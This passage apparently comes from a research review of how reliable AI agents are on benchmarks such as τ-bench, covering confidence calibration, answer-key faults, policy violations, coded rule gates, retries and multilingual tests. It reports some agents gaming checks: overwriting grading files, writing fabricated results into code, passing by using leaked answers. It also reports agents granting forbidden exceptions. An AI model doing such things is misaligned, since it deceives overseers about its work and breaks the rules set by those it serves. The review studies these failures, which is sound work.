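The comparison of fault types is also weak evidence. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs when the only faults were timeouts and in 75 of 80 when they were rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage and describes agents that abandoned the task instead of retrying. That conclusion is plausible, but chance could easily explain a difference of four runs.

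Both models are long outdated, and the tasks are easy. In one, the agent has to book a meeting at 9:00 on a given date, and tasks in the four areas took an average of two to five tool calls. Scores that start so close to 100% leave little room to compare models. These tests are also too narrow to support Gupta's general advice that companies should expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark.

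### Asking the agent how sure it is

After an agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues gave it the full conversation, reminded it to consider any errors, missing steps or unclear instructions, and asked it to rate its confidence in the finished task. They chose this method because any customer can use it. The companies that sell the strongest models generally don't let users inspect their internal calculations, and using a second model to judge each run would add cost and delay.

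An agent that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't show which tasks it got wrong. Suppose it handles ten refunds and gets seven right. A manager with time to check three would have to choose them at random, and would find 0.9 of the three errors on average.

Suppose another agent also gets seven right, but reports 98% confidence on those seven and 92% on the other three. It is badly overconfident, with a calibration score of 0.74, but its discrimination is perfect. The manager can find every error by checking the three cases with the lower ratings.

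Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved in recent models, especially in the Claude family. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

| Model | Accuracy, GAIA | Calibration, GAIA | Discrimination, GAIA | Accuracy, airline | Calibration, airline | Discrimination, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
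| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 59.0% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 71.8% | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 82.1% | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 80.8% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |

An agent's calibration score can improve without any gain in self-knowledge. If an agent reports 100% confidence every time, its calibration score equals its accuracy, so the score rises whenever the agent gets better at the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash fits this pattern closely. Its calibration and accuracy are almost identical on both tests, and its discrimination is only slightly above chance (0.5). GPT-5.5, by contrast, must have expressed real doubt in many GAIA runs, because its accuracy and calibration there imply an average confidence of at most about 75%.

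Claude Opus 4.5 was particularly well calibrated on GAIA, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently rated itself too low. On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues describe all the agents as severely overconfident, with modest improvements only in newer Claude models.

The researchers suggest that success is easier to predict on the airline tasks because the agent has fewer possible actions and can see how the customer reacts. This may help explain why discrimination has improved there and not on GAIA. But all five models in the table still discriminate better on GAIA. A customer's reaction can also mislead, as in the ThinkingBox run where the customer was satisfied but the agent hadn't put the ticket on hold.

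Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether accuracy rises when the agent's least confident answers are left out. It rose modestly for most models on GAIA, but on the airline tasks most confidence ratings were no more useful than choosing at random which answers to leave out.

Stronger models may find it harder to spot their own failures because those failures are less obvious. If a stronger model solves the questions on which a weaker one gets stuck, a larger share of its remaining failures may be wrong answers that look complete. The study doesn't test this explanation.

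### How serious are the errors?

Some failures do much more damage than others, and an agent can break a rule even in a run that ends with the right records. GPT-4o therefore checked the full record of each airline run for four kinds of violation: changes the customer hadn't authorised, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks, and policy exceptions made under pressure from the customer.

Violations have become rarer in recent models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, broke a rule on 33% of tasks, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The rate was 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It did not fall between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (5%) and GPT-5.5 (6%), but it was already low.

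Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exact calculation, but an agent that calculates correctly will still refund the wrong amount if it misreads the fare rules.

It is less clear that violations have become milder. Rabanser and colleagues write that most were of low to moderate severity. They weight low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and count only the worst violation on each task. GPT-5.5's violations on the airline tasks average 0.60. Low and medium violations alone can't average more than 0.5, so at least a fifth of those counted must have been high severity. That is about 1.3% of all its tasks.

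This estimate rests on a handful of violations and on GPT-4o's judgment, and an airline's ordinary requests may be easier than the benchmark's.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have given early warning of real incidents. For example, rewording the instructions given to Replit's coding assistant might have shown whether it would reliably obey a ban on deleting the database. This is plausible, but they didn't test that assistant.

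### With and without a reviewer

When an agent runs unattended, a wrong refund goes out before anyone can stop it. The confidence ratings in this study couldn't prevent that, because the agent gave them only after finishing the task. A shop could ask the agent for a rating before each payment, but the agent would then have less information about how the task went, so the study's scores might not apply to those earlier ratings.

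Staff who review only some of an agent's work could use its ratings to choose which cases to check. Suppose the agent fails in 20% of cases and staff check the 20% with the lowest ratings. Random checks would find 20% of the failures. If the ratings for successes and failures follow two equally wide bell curves, checking the lowest-rated cases would find about 26% of the failures with a discrimination of 0.57, like Gemini 3.5 Flash's on GAIA, and about 46% with GPT-5.5's 0.76.

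Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants have spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person usually reviews their work before it takes effect. They recommend stricter requirements for agents that act alone, such as minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial phase. A shop could also divide the work by risk, letting the agent look up orders and prepare refunds on its own while a person approves every payment, even when the agent reports high confidence.

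## How much of the measured unreliability is the benchmark's fault?

On τ-bench's airline tasks, faults in the test explain a large share of agents' failures but probably much less of the variation between identical runs. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, checked all 50 tasks by hand and found errors in 24, so scores reflect the test writers' mistakes as well as the agents'. Other benchmarks also have faults, some of which make agents look more reliable than they are.

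### A certificate the policy forbids

In one of the faulty tasks, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The airline's policy allows a certificate as compensation only after a change or cancellation. But the answer key included a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy would fail every time.

Other answer keys included the wrong passengers, a charge for free bags, or a cancellation made before the customer had agreed to it. Several accepted only one of the valid outcomes. In one task, the customer wants the second-cheapest flights and two pairs of flights qualify, but only one pair passed.

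Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors capped scores at about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. The airline cap is well above 52%, the share of tasks without errors, because some errors don't stop a correct agent from passing. For example, one answer key listed unnecessary flight searches, but searches don't change the database that the test compares.

The researchers corrected the answer keys and gave the simulated customer more detailed instructions. They then tested three models on the original and revised versions, averaging the results over three runs.

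| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

The corrections removed 61% of GPT-5's failures on the airline tasks, 43% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 18% of Qwen3's. They also moved GPT-5 from last place to first. A wrong answer key lowers a strong agent's score more, because a weak agent would often have failed the task anyway. Faults in a test therefore hide differences between models and account for a larger share of failures as agents improve.

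Some of the corrections are debatable. In one task, the customer says that someone has already approved a cancellation by phone. Under the original answer key, the agent should leave the booking alone, but under the corrected one it should cancel. An airline might well want its agent to refuse until it can verify the claim.

The same faulty airline and shop tasks carried over into τ²-Bench. Sierra repaired many of them for τ³-bench. It used an audit by Amazon, where Cuadron and colleagues work, and fixes from outside contributors, including Anthropic. The repairs addressed incorrect expected actions, ambiguous tasks and loose grading criteria.

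### Why accuracy rose and consistency didn't

Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty tasks instead of correcting them, and compared the results on the remaining 26 with those on all 50. Accuracy rose for all the agents, and predictability and safety improved for almost all of them. Calibration improved most, while consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

The formulas for these metrics explain most of this pattern. Suppose an agent solves each of eight sound tasks with probability 0.9 and always reports 90% confidence. Rewording the requests lowers its success rate on these tasks to 81%. Now add two tasks that it always fails because their answer keys are wrong.

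| Metric | Eight sound tasks | With two faulty tasks added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 72% |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The faulty tasks make the agent look less accurate and badly overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the change in calibration to wrong answer keys, which make an agent look overconfident when it confidently solves a task. The faulty tasks also raise outcome consistency, because an agent that fails a task in every run is perfectly consistent. They don't affect robustness, because they lower accuracy by the same proportion with and without rewording.

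Ambiguous tasks, by contrast, make agents look less consistent than they are. An agent that alternates between the two valid pairs of flights passes some runs and fails others, even though it is right every time. Vague instructions can do the same. In some shop tasks, the simulated customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and only one counts as correct. Cuadron and colleagues judged the instructions too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks.

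Even if all 24 of the dropped tasks had vague instructions, at least seven of the remaining 26 must have too. Unless Rabanser and colleagues also adopted the more detailed instructions, some of the inconsistency they measured on those 26 may still come from the benchmark.

Dropping almost half the tasks also changes the mix of easy and hard ones, so the gains in accuracy and safety may not come entirely from removing errors.

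### Passing without doing the work

Some benchmark faults raise scores. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks. In the tasks it passes, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the database stays the same. GPT-4o, which attempted the tasks, passed about 35% of the full set.

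The do-nothing agent would also have a pass^k of 38% for every k, because its behavior never varies. Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%, but that figure applies only to an agent that does nothing. A real agent that correctly refuses a forbidden change should pass, but the test can't distinguish that refusal from a crash.

Dropping the 24 faulty tasks doesn't solve this problem, because the original answer key left the database unchanged in only four or five of them. If both audits used the same version of the test, an agent that did nothing would pass 14 or 15 of the 26 clean tasks, more than half. Four of the 13 agents on Princeton's results page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, have an accuracy of 50% or less, which would be worse than doing nothing.

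Zhu and colleagues used such cases to build a checklist with two main criteria. An agent should be able to succeed only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure, and a passing grade should mean that the agent completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with the first criterion and seven with the second. The table gives examples from four of those benchmarks and from CVE-Bench, which the team helped to repair.

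| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Software jobs | Agents can overwrite the files that check their work | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Attacks on websites | One check looks for a delay command in a log, even if it never ran | About 33% too high |
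| WebArena | Use of websites | Checks ignore irrelevant text, and a model judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld | Use of a desktop computer | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low on the browser tasks for one agent |

These effects differ in their relevance to published scores. The 100% on SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by cheating, while the OSWorld figure comes from testing a real agent. OSWorld also shows that a benchmark can become less accurate without anyone editing it.

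An agent can also pass because the developers gave it the answers by mistake. The official τ-bench software included an agent that received a file of worked examples before each task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that they had spent about $1,000 testing models with this agent before discovering that the file contained tasks from the test itself. They could not see the leak in the scores and found it only by having a language model search the run records for suspicious behaviour.

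The Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed this agent's results on 8 December 2025. Kapoor and colleagues don't estimate how much the leak raised its scores. The leak could have made the agent look more consistent as well as more accurate, since copying a known solution leaves less room for variation.

Kapoor and colleagues also found eight cases in AssistantBench, a test of web research, where an agent came across the correct answer online, in a public copy of the test or in a research paper. On two tests of scientific programming, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the checks.

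### Simulated users who invent details

A simulated user can make an agent fail by giving it false information. The ThinkingBox team tested for this by checking 19,390 replies from its simulated user across 15 sets of agent runs (*One Success Isn't Reliability*). Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, judged whether each reply was consistent with the user's instructions and the conversation so far. When the models disagreed, they debated the case for up to five rounds.

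The judges flagged 6.3% of the replies for a contradiction or an unsupported claim that mattered to the task. Two people reviewed 60 flagged replies and 60 unflagged ones without knowing the judges' verdicts. Both agreed with the judges on all 60 unflagged replies, but one confirmed only 32 of the flagged replies and the other only 30. The true error rate is therefore probably closer to 3% than to 6%. The sample covers 15,000 conversations, so at most about 4% of them would contain a real error.

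Benchmark error is too small to explain most failures, since even the best agent on ThinkingBox fails a third of its runs. But it matters more for pass^20.

The errors also affect some agents much more than others. The judges flagged 0.4% of replies in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B but 23.9% in those with GPT-5.2, although the simulated user was the same model with the same instructions. The simulated user may make up details when an agent asks for information missing from the user's instructions. Conversations with GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3 accounted for half of all flags, so comparisons involving these two agents are less reliable than one would expect from the overall error rate.

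The audit may also miss some of the simulated user's errors, because once the user has invented a detail, the judges can treat later repetitions of it as consistent with the conversation.

In other ways, a simulated user makes the agent's job easier. ThinkingBox's simulated user never deliberately imitates the way real customers misremember order numbers, change their minds or lose patience. The audit doesn't measure how much this helps the agent, because it compared the simulated user's replies with its instructions, not with what real customers say.

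### Judges that make mistakes

Model judges add errors of their own. In the ThinkingBox audit, relying on the judges' flags alone would have roughly doubled the estimated error rate. ShellBench's judge also graded some work inconsistently, so an agent that produced the same work every time could still get mixed results.

Wrong verdicts by a model judge have little effect on ThinkingBox's own scores, because a model judges part of the result in only 30 tasks. They can affect the safety scores of Rabanser and colleagues more. Each agent has only a few violations, so one or two wrong verdicts can noticeably change a severity score.

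### One model in two harnesses

The harness can change a score as much as the choice of model. *TAU-bench Airline* lists 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting twice, with one run of the 50 original tasks per entry. The two scores for each combination differ by 20 points on average. The second entry in each pair presumably comes from a general-purpose harness that Kapoor and colleagues also used for this test.

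| Model | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high effort | 56% | 18% |
| o3 | 54% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% |

With 50 tasks and one run, chance could easily produce the 4-point gap for Claude Opus 4.1, but not the 38-point gap for o4-mini. The higher score ties o4-mini for first place on the leaderboard, while the lower one puts it near the bottom and came from a run that cost almost twice as much.

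The best harness varies by model. Kapoor and colleagues found that, on a web-browsing test, Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI's models in another. A controlled comparison needs to use the same harness for every model, but that harness can still favour one company's models.

The effect may be smaller for today's models. On ShellBench, the choice of harness made little difference on average, although it mattered for some models. The models in the table date from 2025, and developers have had time to improve both models and harnesses since.

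Technical faults can also look like mistakes by the agent. If an agent reaches a provider's request limit and doesn't report the error, the test records a wrong answer. On three tests of web research and scientific programming, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues couldn't tell how many of these tasks would otherwise have succeeded, because they would have had to return to the moment of each fault, remove it and continue the run.

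Even the model can change between runs. When DeepSeek released a new version of its R1 model, the hosting company Together AI began serving it under the old name the same day. A tester who ran half the attempts before the switch and half after would have counted differences between the two versions as inconsistency in a single model.

### Which findings hold up?

Removing the faulty tasks does not eliminate inconsistency between runs. The outcome consistency scores on *τ-bench (airline, clean)* are all multiples of 1/26, so they appear to use the formula from the study's preprint, which gives the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. By that measure, the 13 agents had mixed results on between 6 and 18 of the 26 clean tasks. The most accurate agent (83.1%) had mixed results on 6 tasks, and another with 78.5% accuracy had mixed results on 13.

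Vague instructions may explain some of these mixed results, but the difference between the two agents is harder to attribute to the benchmark because both faced the same tasks. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 on ThinkingBox is also too large to dismiss, although errors by the simulated user probably exaggerate it.

Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability has improved slowly also holds up fairly well, because their main results exclude the 24 faulty tasks and they used the same harness for every model on each test.

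Older airline scores, such as those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are much weaker evidence of how often the models really failed, because they include the faulty tasks. Rankings based on these scores are also doubtful, as GPT-5's move from last place to first shows.

An earlier comparison of consistency also needs revising, because wrong answer keys could have produced the same pattern. On τ²-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about the same average score on airline and telecom tasks, but its pass^k fell faster in telecom. This looked like a sign that guiding a customer through a repair makes an agent less consistent. But if an agent always fails the faulty airline tasks, it must do better on the other airline tasks to reach the same average, so its pass^k will fall more slowly there.

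Tasks that an agent never solves are weaker evidence of inability than they seem, because a wrong answer key also produces a failure every time. Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting unexpected results, such as easy tasks that agents always fail. This helps but doesn't catch every error. Yao and colleagues did it for the shop tasks before releasing τ-bench, yet some of the answer keys were still wrong.

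## What makes agents more reliable, and by how much?

Several methods raise an agent's average score, but few studies show whether the agent also succeeds more consistently. The best evidence of greater consistency comes from software that blocks forbidden tool calls, which made agents more consistent on airline tasks but not on shop tasks. Reasoning before each answer and using a harness that suits the model can also help. Developers can also retrain the model, check its actions before they take effect, or have it start again.

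### Training on finished tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* describes how the ThinkingBox team trained three Qwen models on the outcomes of whole tasks. After each run, a program applied the benchmark's usual checks and gave the model a reward of 1 if every check passed and 0 otherwise, with no partial credit for valid calls or progress.

The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt each task several times, in this case eight. In its standard form, it scores run i as

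Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

where rᵢ is the run's own reward, and the average and standard deviation cover all eight runs. Training makes the choices in high-scoring runs more likely and those in low-scoring runs less likely. If two of the eight runs succeed, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight end the same way, no run is better than the average and the model learns nothing. The team therefore picked tasks that the untrained model seemed to solve sometimes but not always.

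| Model | Training tasks | pass@1 before | pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 187 | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 168 | 32.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 157 | 5.7% | 13.3% |

None of the training tasks are among the 507 test tasks, so the models can't have memorised the answers. A different model also played the user during training. But the agents were trained and tested in the same software, so the gains may not carry over to a company with other tools and policies. The paper reports results for the best checkpoint (saved version) from each training run without explaining how the team chose it. If the team chose it by test score, the reported gains are slightly too high.

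Waiting for a better model can work about as well as training the current one. Qwen3.6-27B gained 20 points from training, but its successor of the same size scored almost as high without that training.

The paper doesn't report pass^20 for the trained models, so we don't know whether they became more consistent. We can't infer it from the nine-point rise in Qwen3.8-27B's pass@1. An agent whose success rate on a task rises from 50% to 60% still has almost no chance of passing 20 times in a row, while a rise from 90% to 100% increases that chance from 12% to 100%. Training could have produced either kind of improvement, because the training tasks for this model ranged from hard to fairly easy.

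This remedy is expensive. Training Qwen3.8-27B took 24 Nvidia H100 chips, and a company would also need a resettable copy of its systems, many tasks with known correct outcomes, and a model whose weights it can change. The reward may also be incomplete, because the checks in most ThinkingBox test tasks don't cover what the agent tells the customer. If the training tasks are similar, an agent that makes the correct change gets the same reward whether or not it tells the customer the truth.

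### Asking before acting

Cuadron and colleagues add checks before state-changing calls without changing the model. These calls made up only 14–18% of agents' steps on τ-bench. The researchers compared the number of state-changing calls in each run with the number in a correct solution. Each extra or missing state-changing call was associated with 55–96% lower odds of success, compared with 1–19% for each extra or missing lookup. The scoring explains part of this difference, because an extra lookup can't make the final records wrong, as an extra change usually does.

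Their system, SABER, uses a second model to support the agent in three ways:

- **Confirmation:** before a state-changing call, the second model describes the call in plain language and asks the user to approve it.
- **Reminders:** it adds a short summary of the relevant rules and tool limits to the agent's reasoning.
- **Context cleaning:** it summarises earlier parts of the conversation and brings back only those that bear on the user's latest message.

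The table shows average success over three runs on the corrected τ-bench tasks.

| Model | Airline, without | Airline, with SABER | Shop, without | Shop, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |

The weakest agent gained the most. GPT-5's gains are small enough to be due to chance, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on the shop tasks. Qwen3's gain depended on which model helped it. When Qwen3 acted as its own helper, its airline score rose by only about 10 points.

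The researchers tested reminders and confirmation with Qwen3, both separately and together. On airline tasks, each added about 10 points, and the two together added 21. On shop tasks, either one alone added about 14 points, but both together added only 11. The researchers didn't measure the effect of context cleaning by itself.

SABER interrupts the user about once every six turns, and the second model adds cost. Testing with a simulated user may also overstate the benefit of confirmation, because the simulated user has written instructions about what it wants. A real customer in a hurry might approve a $62 refund for a $14 mug. SABER doesn't check the agent's next action after the user replies, so a badly corrected call can still go through.

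Customers also have no reason to enforce a company's rules against themselves. In the ThinkingBox run where an insurer's agent granted a forbidden third payment arrangement, the customer had asked for the extension and would surely have confirmed it. Reminding the agent of the limit might have helped, but the agent could still have ignored the reminder.

### Rules in code

A company can enforce some of its rules with a program, often called a gate, that inspects each tool call and refuses forbidden ones. The airline tasks in τ²-Bench suit this well because the booking system doesn't check the airline's cancellation rules, so an agent that tries to cancel an ineligible booking will succeed. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline's policy warns of this twice.

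In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to translate the written policies into rules. Many of its first attempts were unusable. For example, it turned a clause about verifying the customer's identity before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was verified, including the two tools that verify customers. A second program, which didn't use a model, repaired or rejected such rules, after which 10 of 79 candidate rules remained for the airline and 5 of 53 for the shop.

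The finished gate relies only on tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't get past it by claiming that the user agreed. Yu and colleagues tested it with a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 4.

| Metric | Without gate | With gate | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pass@1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | +8.4 | −1.2 to +18.0 |
| Airline pass^2 | 27.4% | 40.6% | +13.2 | +2.6 to +24.0 |
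| Airline pass^4 | 21.2% | 34.4% | +13.2 | +0.8 to +25.6 |
| Shop pass@1 | 52.4% | 50.2% | −2.2 | −7.9 to +3.5 |
| Shop pass^4 | 24.6% | 22.8% | −1.8 | −9.6 to +6.1 |

Consistency rose more clearly than average success on airline tasks, and neither changed significantly on shop tasks. The gate reduced rule-breaking in both. According to a separate set of hand-written rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on shop tasks. These figures assume that every change needs its own confirmation. If one confirmation can cover several announced changes, the starting rates are only 36.8% and 13.6%.

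Part of the airline gain comes from the agent making fewer state-changing calls. It made 116 in 250 runs with the gate, compared with 353 without it. The drop was larger with a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose state-changing calls fell from 413 to 28 while its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 of 250 runs. Those 28 calls can have changed records in at most 28 runs, so at least 89 of the 117 successful runs changed no records.

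Making no change is the right outcome when a customer asks for something the policy forbids. But the test also passes an agent that makes no change because it got stuck, which is how Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent passed so many airline tasks. The gate clearly prevents harmful changes, but it is less clear whether it helps agents complete the changes customers are entitled to.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, found no gain in task success from a gate that refuses tool calls that break a rule. They wrote 45 rules for the airline, shop and telecom tasks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the gate applies the rules exactly as written. The proof doesn't show that the rules match the company's policy, so people still had to check that. Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters attempted each task once under each condition. Average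 success was 72.7% without the gate, 68.9% when the gate only refused a call, and 70.9% when the refusal also included the broken rule and a hint. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% could be due to chance.

Explaining a refusal helped four of the five models but lowered the largest model's success rate from 75.9% to 71.2%. With only one run per task, the experiment can't measure pass^k.

The two studies may disagree because their agents broke rules at very different rates. Sankar and colleagues found forbidden calls that had changed records in only about 2% of the runs without a gate, so a gate had few failures to prevent. Yu and colleagues cite *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), in which a gate raised success from 58% to 98% on six selected airline and shop tasks. A gain that large is plausible where rule-breaking causes most failures, but six selected tasks are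 weak evidence about other tasks.

A gate of this kind takes microseconds per call. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a rival system in which a language model checks each state-changing call, runs took 74% longer. The larger burden of a coded gate is writing and maintaining the rules, and a rule that is too strict will block legitimate work. In a separate security test, Sankar and colleagues allowed agents only to read records, and success on ordinary requests fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

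A gate also can't make an agent take a step it has skipped. In the mug example, code could reject a refund after day 30, above the price of the mug or without the customer's consent. It couldn't easily detect that the agent never issued a refund that was due, and such omissions were common in ThinkingBox's failed runs.

### When does trying again help?

A second attempt helps only if someone or something notices that the first one failed, and if its effects can be reversed. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt. A check detects a share d of its failures, and the company can undo a share u of those before the agent tries once more. If the attempts are independent and the check never rejects a success, the success rate becomes

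p + (1 − p) × d × u × p

The table uses p = 80%. The last column shows the chance of eight successes in a row when each run allows this retry.

| Failures detected | Of those, undone | Success rate | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% | 17% |
| One third | All | 85% | 28% |
| Half | Half | 84% | 25% |
| Half | All | 88% | 36% |
| All | All | 96% | 72% |

Retries could therefore raise pass^k a great deal, but only with good detection of failures. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a wrong action that appears to succeed. For example, a command with an invented option may run and do something slightly different from what the agent intended, instead of returning an error. The paper proposes checking actions before they run, so that a hidden mistake becomes a visible error that the agent can recover from.

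Silent failures are common in business tasks. About two thirds of ThinkingBox's failed runs looked like successes, so a harness that checked only for a final error or an unfinished conversation would catch at most a third of failures, as in the second row of the table.

Undoing the first attempt is often just as hard. If an agent refunds $62 for the mug, notices the mistake and then refunds the correct $14, the customer has received $76. A shop could let the agent work on a copy of its records and apply the changes only after checking them, but it can't recall an email or be sure of getting a payment back.

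False alarms lower the success rate further. If the check wrongly rejects 10% of successful runs and the agent repeats those refunds without reversing the originals, the rate falls by eight percentage points. Pan and colleagues list runaway retries as a way agents fail and rollback as a remedy, but they don't measure either.

### Restarting runs that drift

A monitor might also restart a run before it fails. Lee uses recorded Toolathlon runs to estimate the effect of restarting the third of runs whose tools, three quarters of the way through, overlapped least with those used in most successful runs. Success among the restarted runs would rise 8.8 points, from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not restart any agents and leaves that trial to later work.

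The estimate assumes that choosing more typical tools causes success, which the recorded runs can't establish. It also assumes that a restarted run would use tools as typical as those in the model's successful runs. A fresh attempt at these tasks succeeds 49.4% of the time, so a plain restart might gain only about half as much.

The benefit across all tasks would be small. Lee's calculation covers only the 22.5% of model–task pairs with mixed results, and assumes that a third of their runs are restarted. If restarts changed nothing elsewhere, the overall success rate would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. A live monitor would also need a set of earlier successful runs for comparison, and it couldn't detect exactly when a run was three quarters finished. Each restart would discard most of a run, and nearly half of the discarded runs would have succeeded.

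### Keeping notes and clearing context

Letting agents keep notes during long tasks helped none of the ten open models that Khanal and colleagues tested. The agent could save an observation at any time, and the harness then showed it all its notes at every later step. On tasks that take people more than 30 minutes, the average partial-credit score fell for six models and stayed about the same for four. Kimi K2.5 had the largest drop, from 0.85 to 0.71. In the researchers' earlier results on shorter tasks, two Llama models had improved slightly with notes.

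The researchers think the notes used up steps and space in the context, so some of the harm may come from the harness's limits on steps and input. The result might be better with higher limits, or with a newer model that takes more useful notes.

The result applies to one simple design, in which notes accumulate and the model sees all of them every time. SABER's context cleaning instead removes most of the old conversation and retrieves only the relevant parts. The system that includes it raised some scores, but without a separate test of the cleaning, we can't tell whether it helped. Khanal and colleagues also suggest saving an agent's progress and continuing with an empty context when its tool use becomes disorganised, but they haven't tested this.

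### Which remedies raise pass^k?

| Remedy | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| Training on outcomes | +8 to +20 points | Not reported |
| SABER | −1 to +20 points on the corrected tasks | Not reported |
| Rules in code, Yu and colleagues | Airline +8, shop −2, neither significant | pass^4: airline +13, shop −2 (not significant) |
| Rules in code with explanations, Sankar and colleagues | −2 points, not significant | Not measured |
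| Restarting drifted runs | +9 points among restarted runs (estimate) | Not estimated |
| Keeping notes | No gain in partial credit on long tasks | Not reported |

The FIRE experiment also suggests that well-placed restrictions mainly improve consistency. They can prevent occasional mistakes on tasks the agent can already do, but they don't enable it to solve tasks it couldn't before.

Coded limits on refunds are a sensible first step for a shop, since they are cheap to run and prevent costly mistakes even if the agent's average score doesn't change. Training has more potential for tasks that no simple rule covers. Its effect on consistency would be easy to check, because the ThinkingBox team ran its trained models 20 times on every test task and could calculate their pass^20 without new runs.

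## Do the English results hold in other languages taken singly?

When agents repeat a task in another language, they succeed on some attempts and fail on others, much as they do in English. Most also succeed less often than in English. In the best-controlled comparison, their success rate fell more when they had to succeed three times in English than when they did the task once in another language.

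Most of the evidence so far comes from tests in English, with Chinese the main exception. *BabelArena* describes agent benchmarks as concentrated in those two languages, and *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes Korean ones as still scarce.

### Korean, Japanese and Chinese

*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces 145 Korean tasks that use live government and financial data. The agent chooses from 2,318 functions with Korean descriptions, and tasks take five calls on average. In one task, the agent must work out how far a company's share price is above a floor price set in one of its bonds. It has to look up the company's official code, use it to find the bond, fetch the share's latest closing price, and calculate the difference.

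Open models often skipped the first lookup. When a service split its results over several pages, they also answered using only the first page, a mistake that produces no error message.

Each model attempted every task four times. The last column below shows the share of runs that succeeded, counting only tasks the model solved at least once. It is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | Success on tasks solved at least once |
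|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.6% | 82.1% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.8% | 56.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.1% | 46.9% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.8% | 46.9% | 70% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B have almost the same average, but Claude's 270 successful runs are spread over 119 tasks and Qwen's 260 over 82. Two agents on ThinkingBox also had nearly equal accuracy but differed widely in consistency. Some of the variation may come from the live services.

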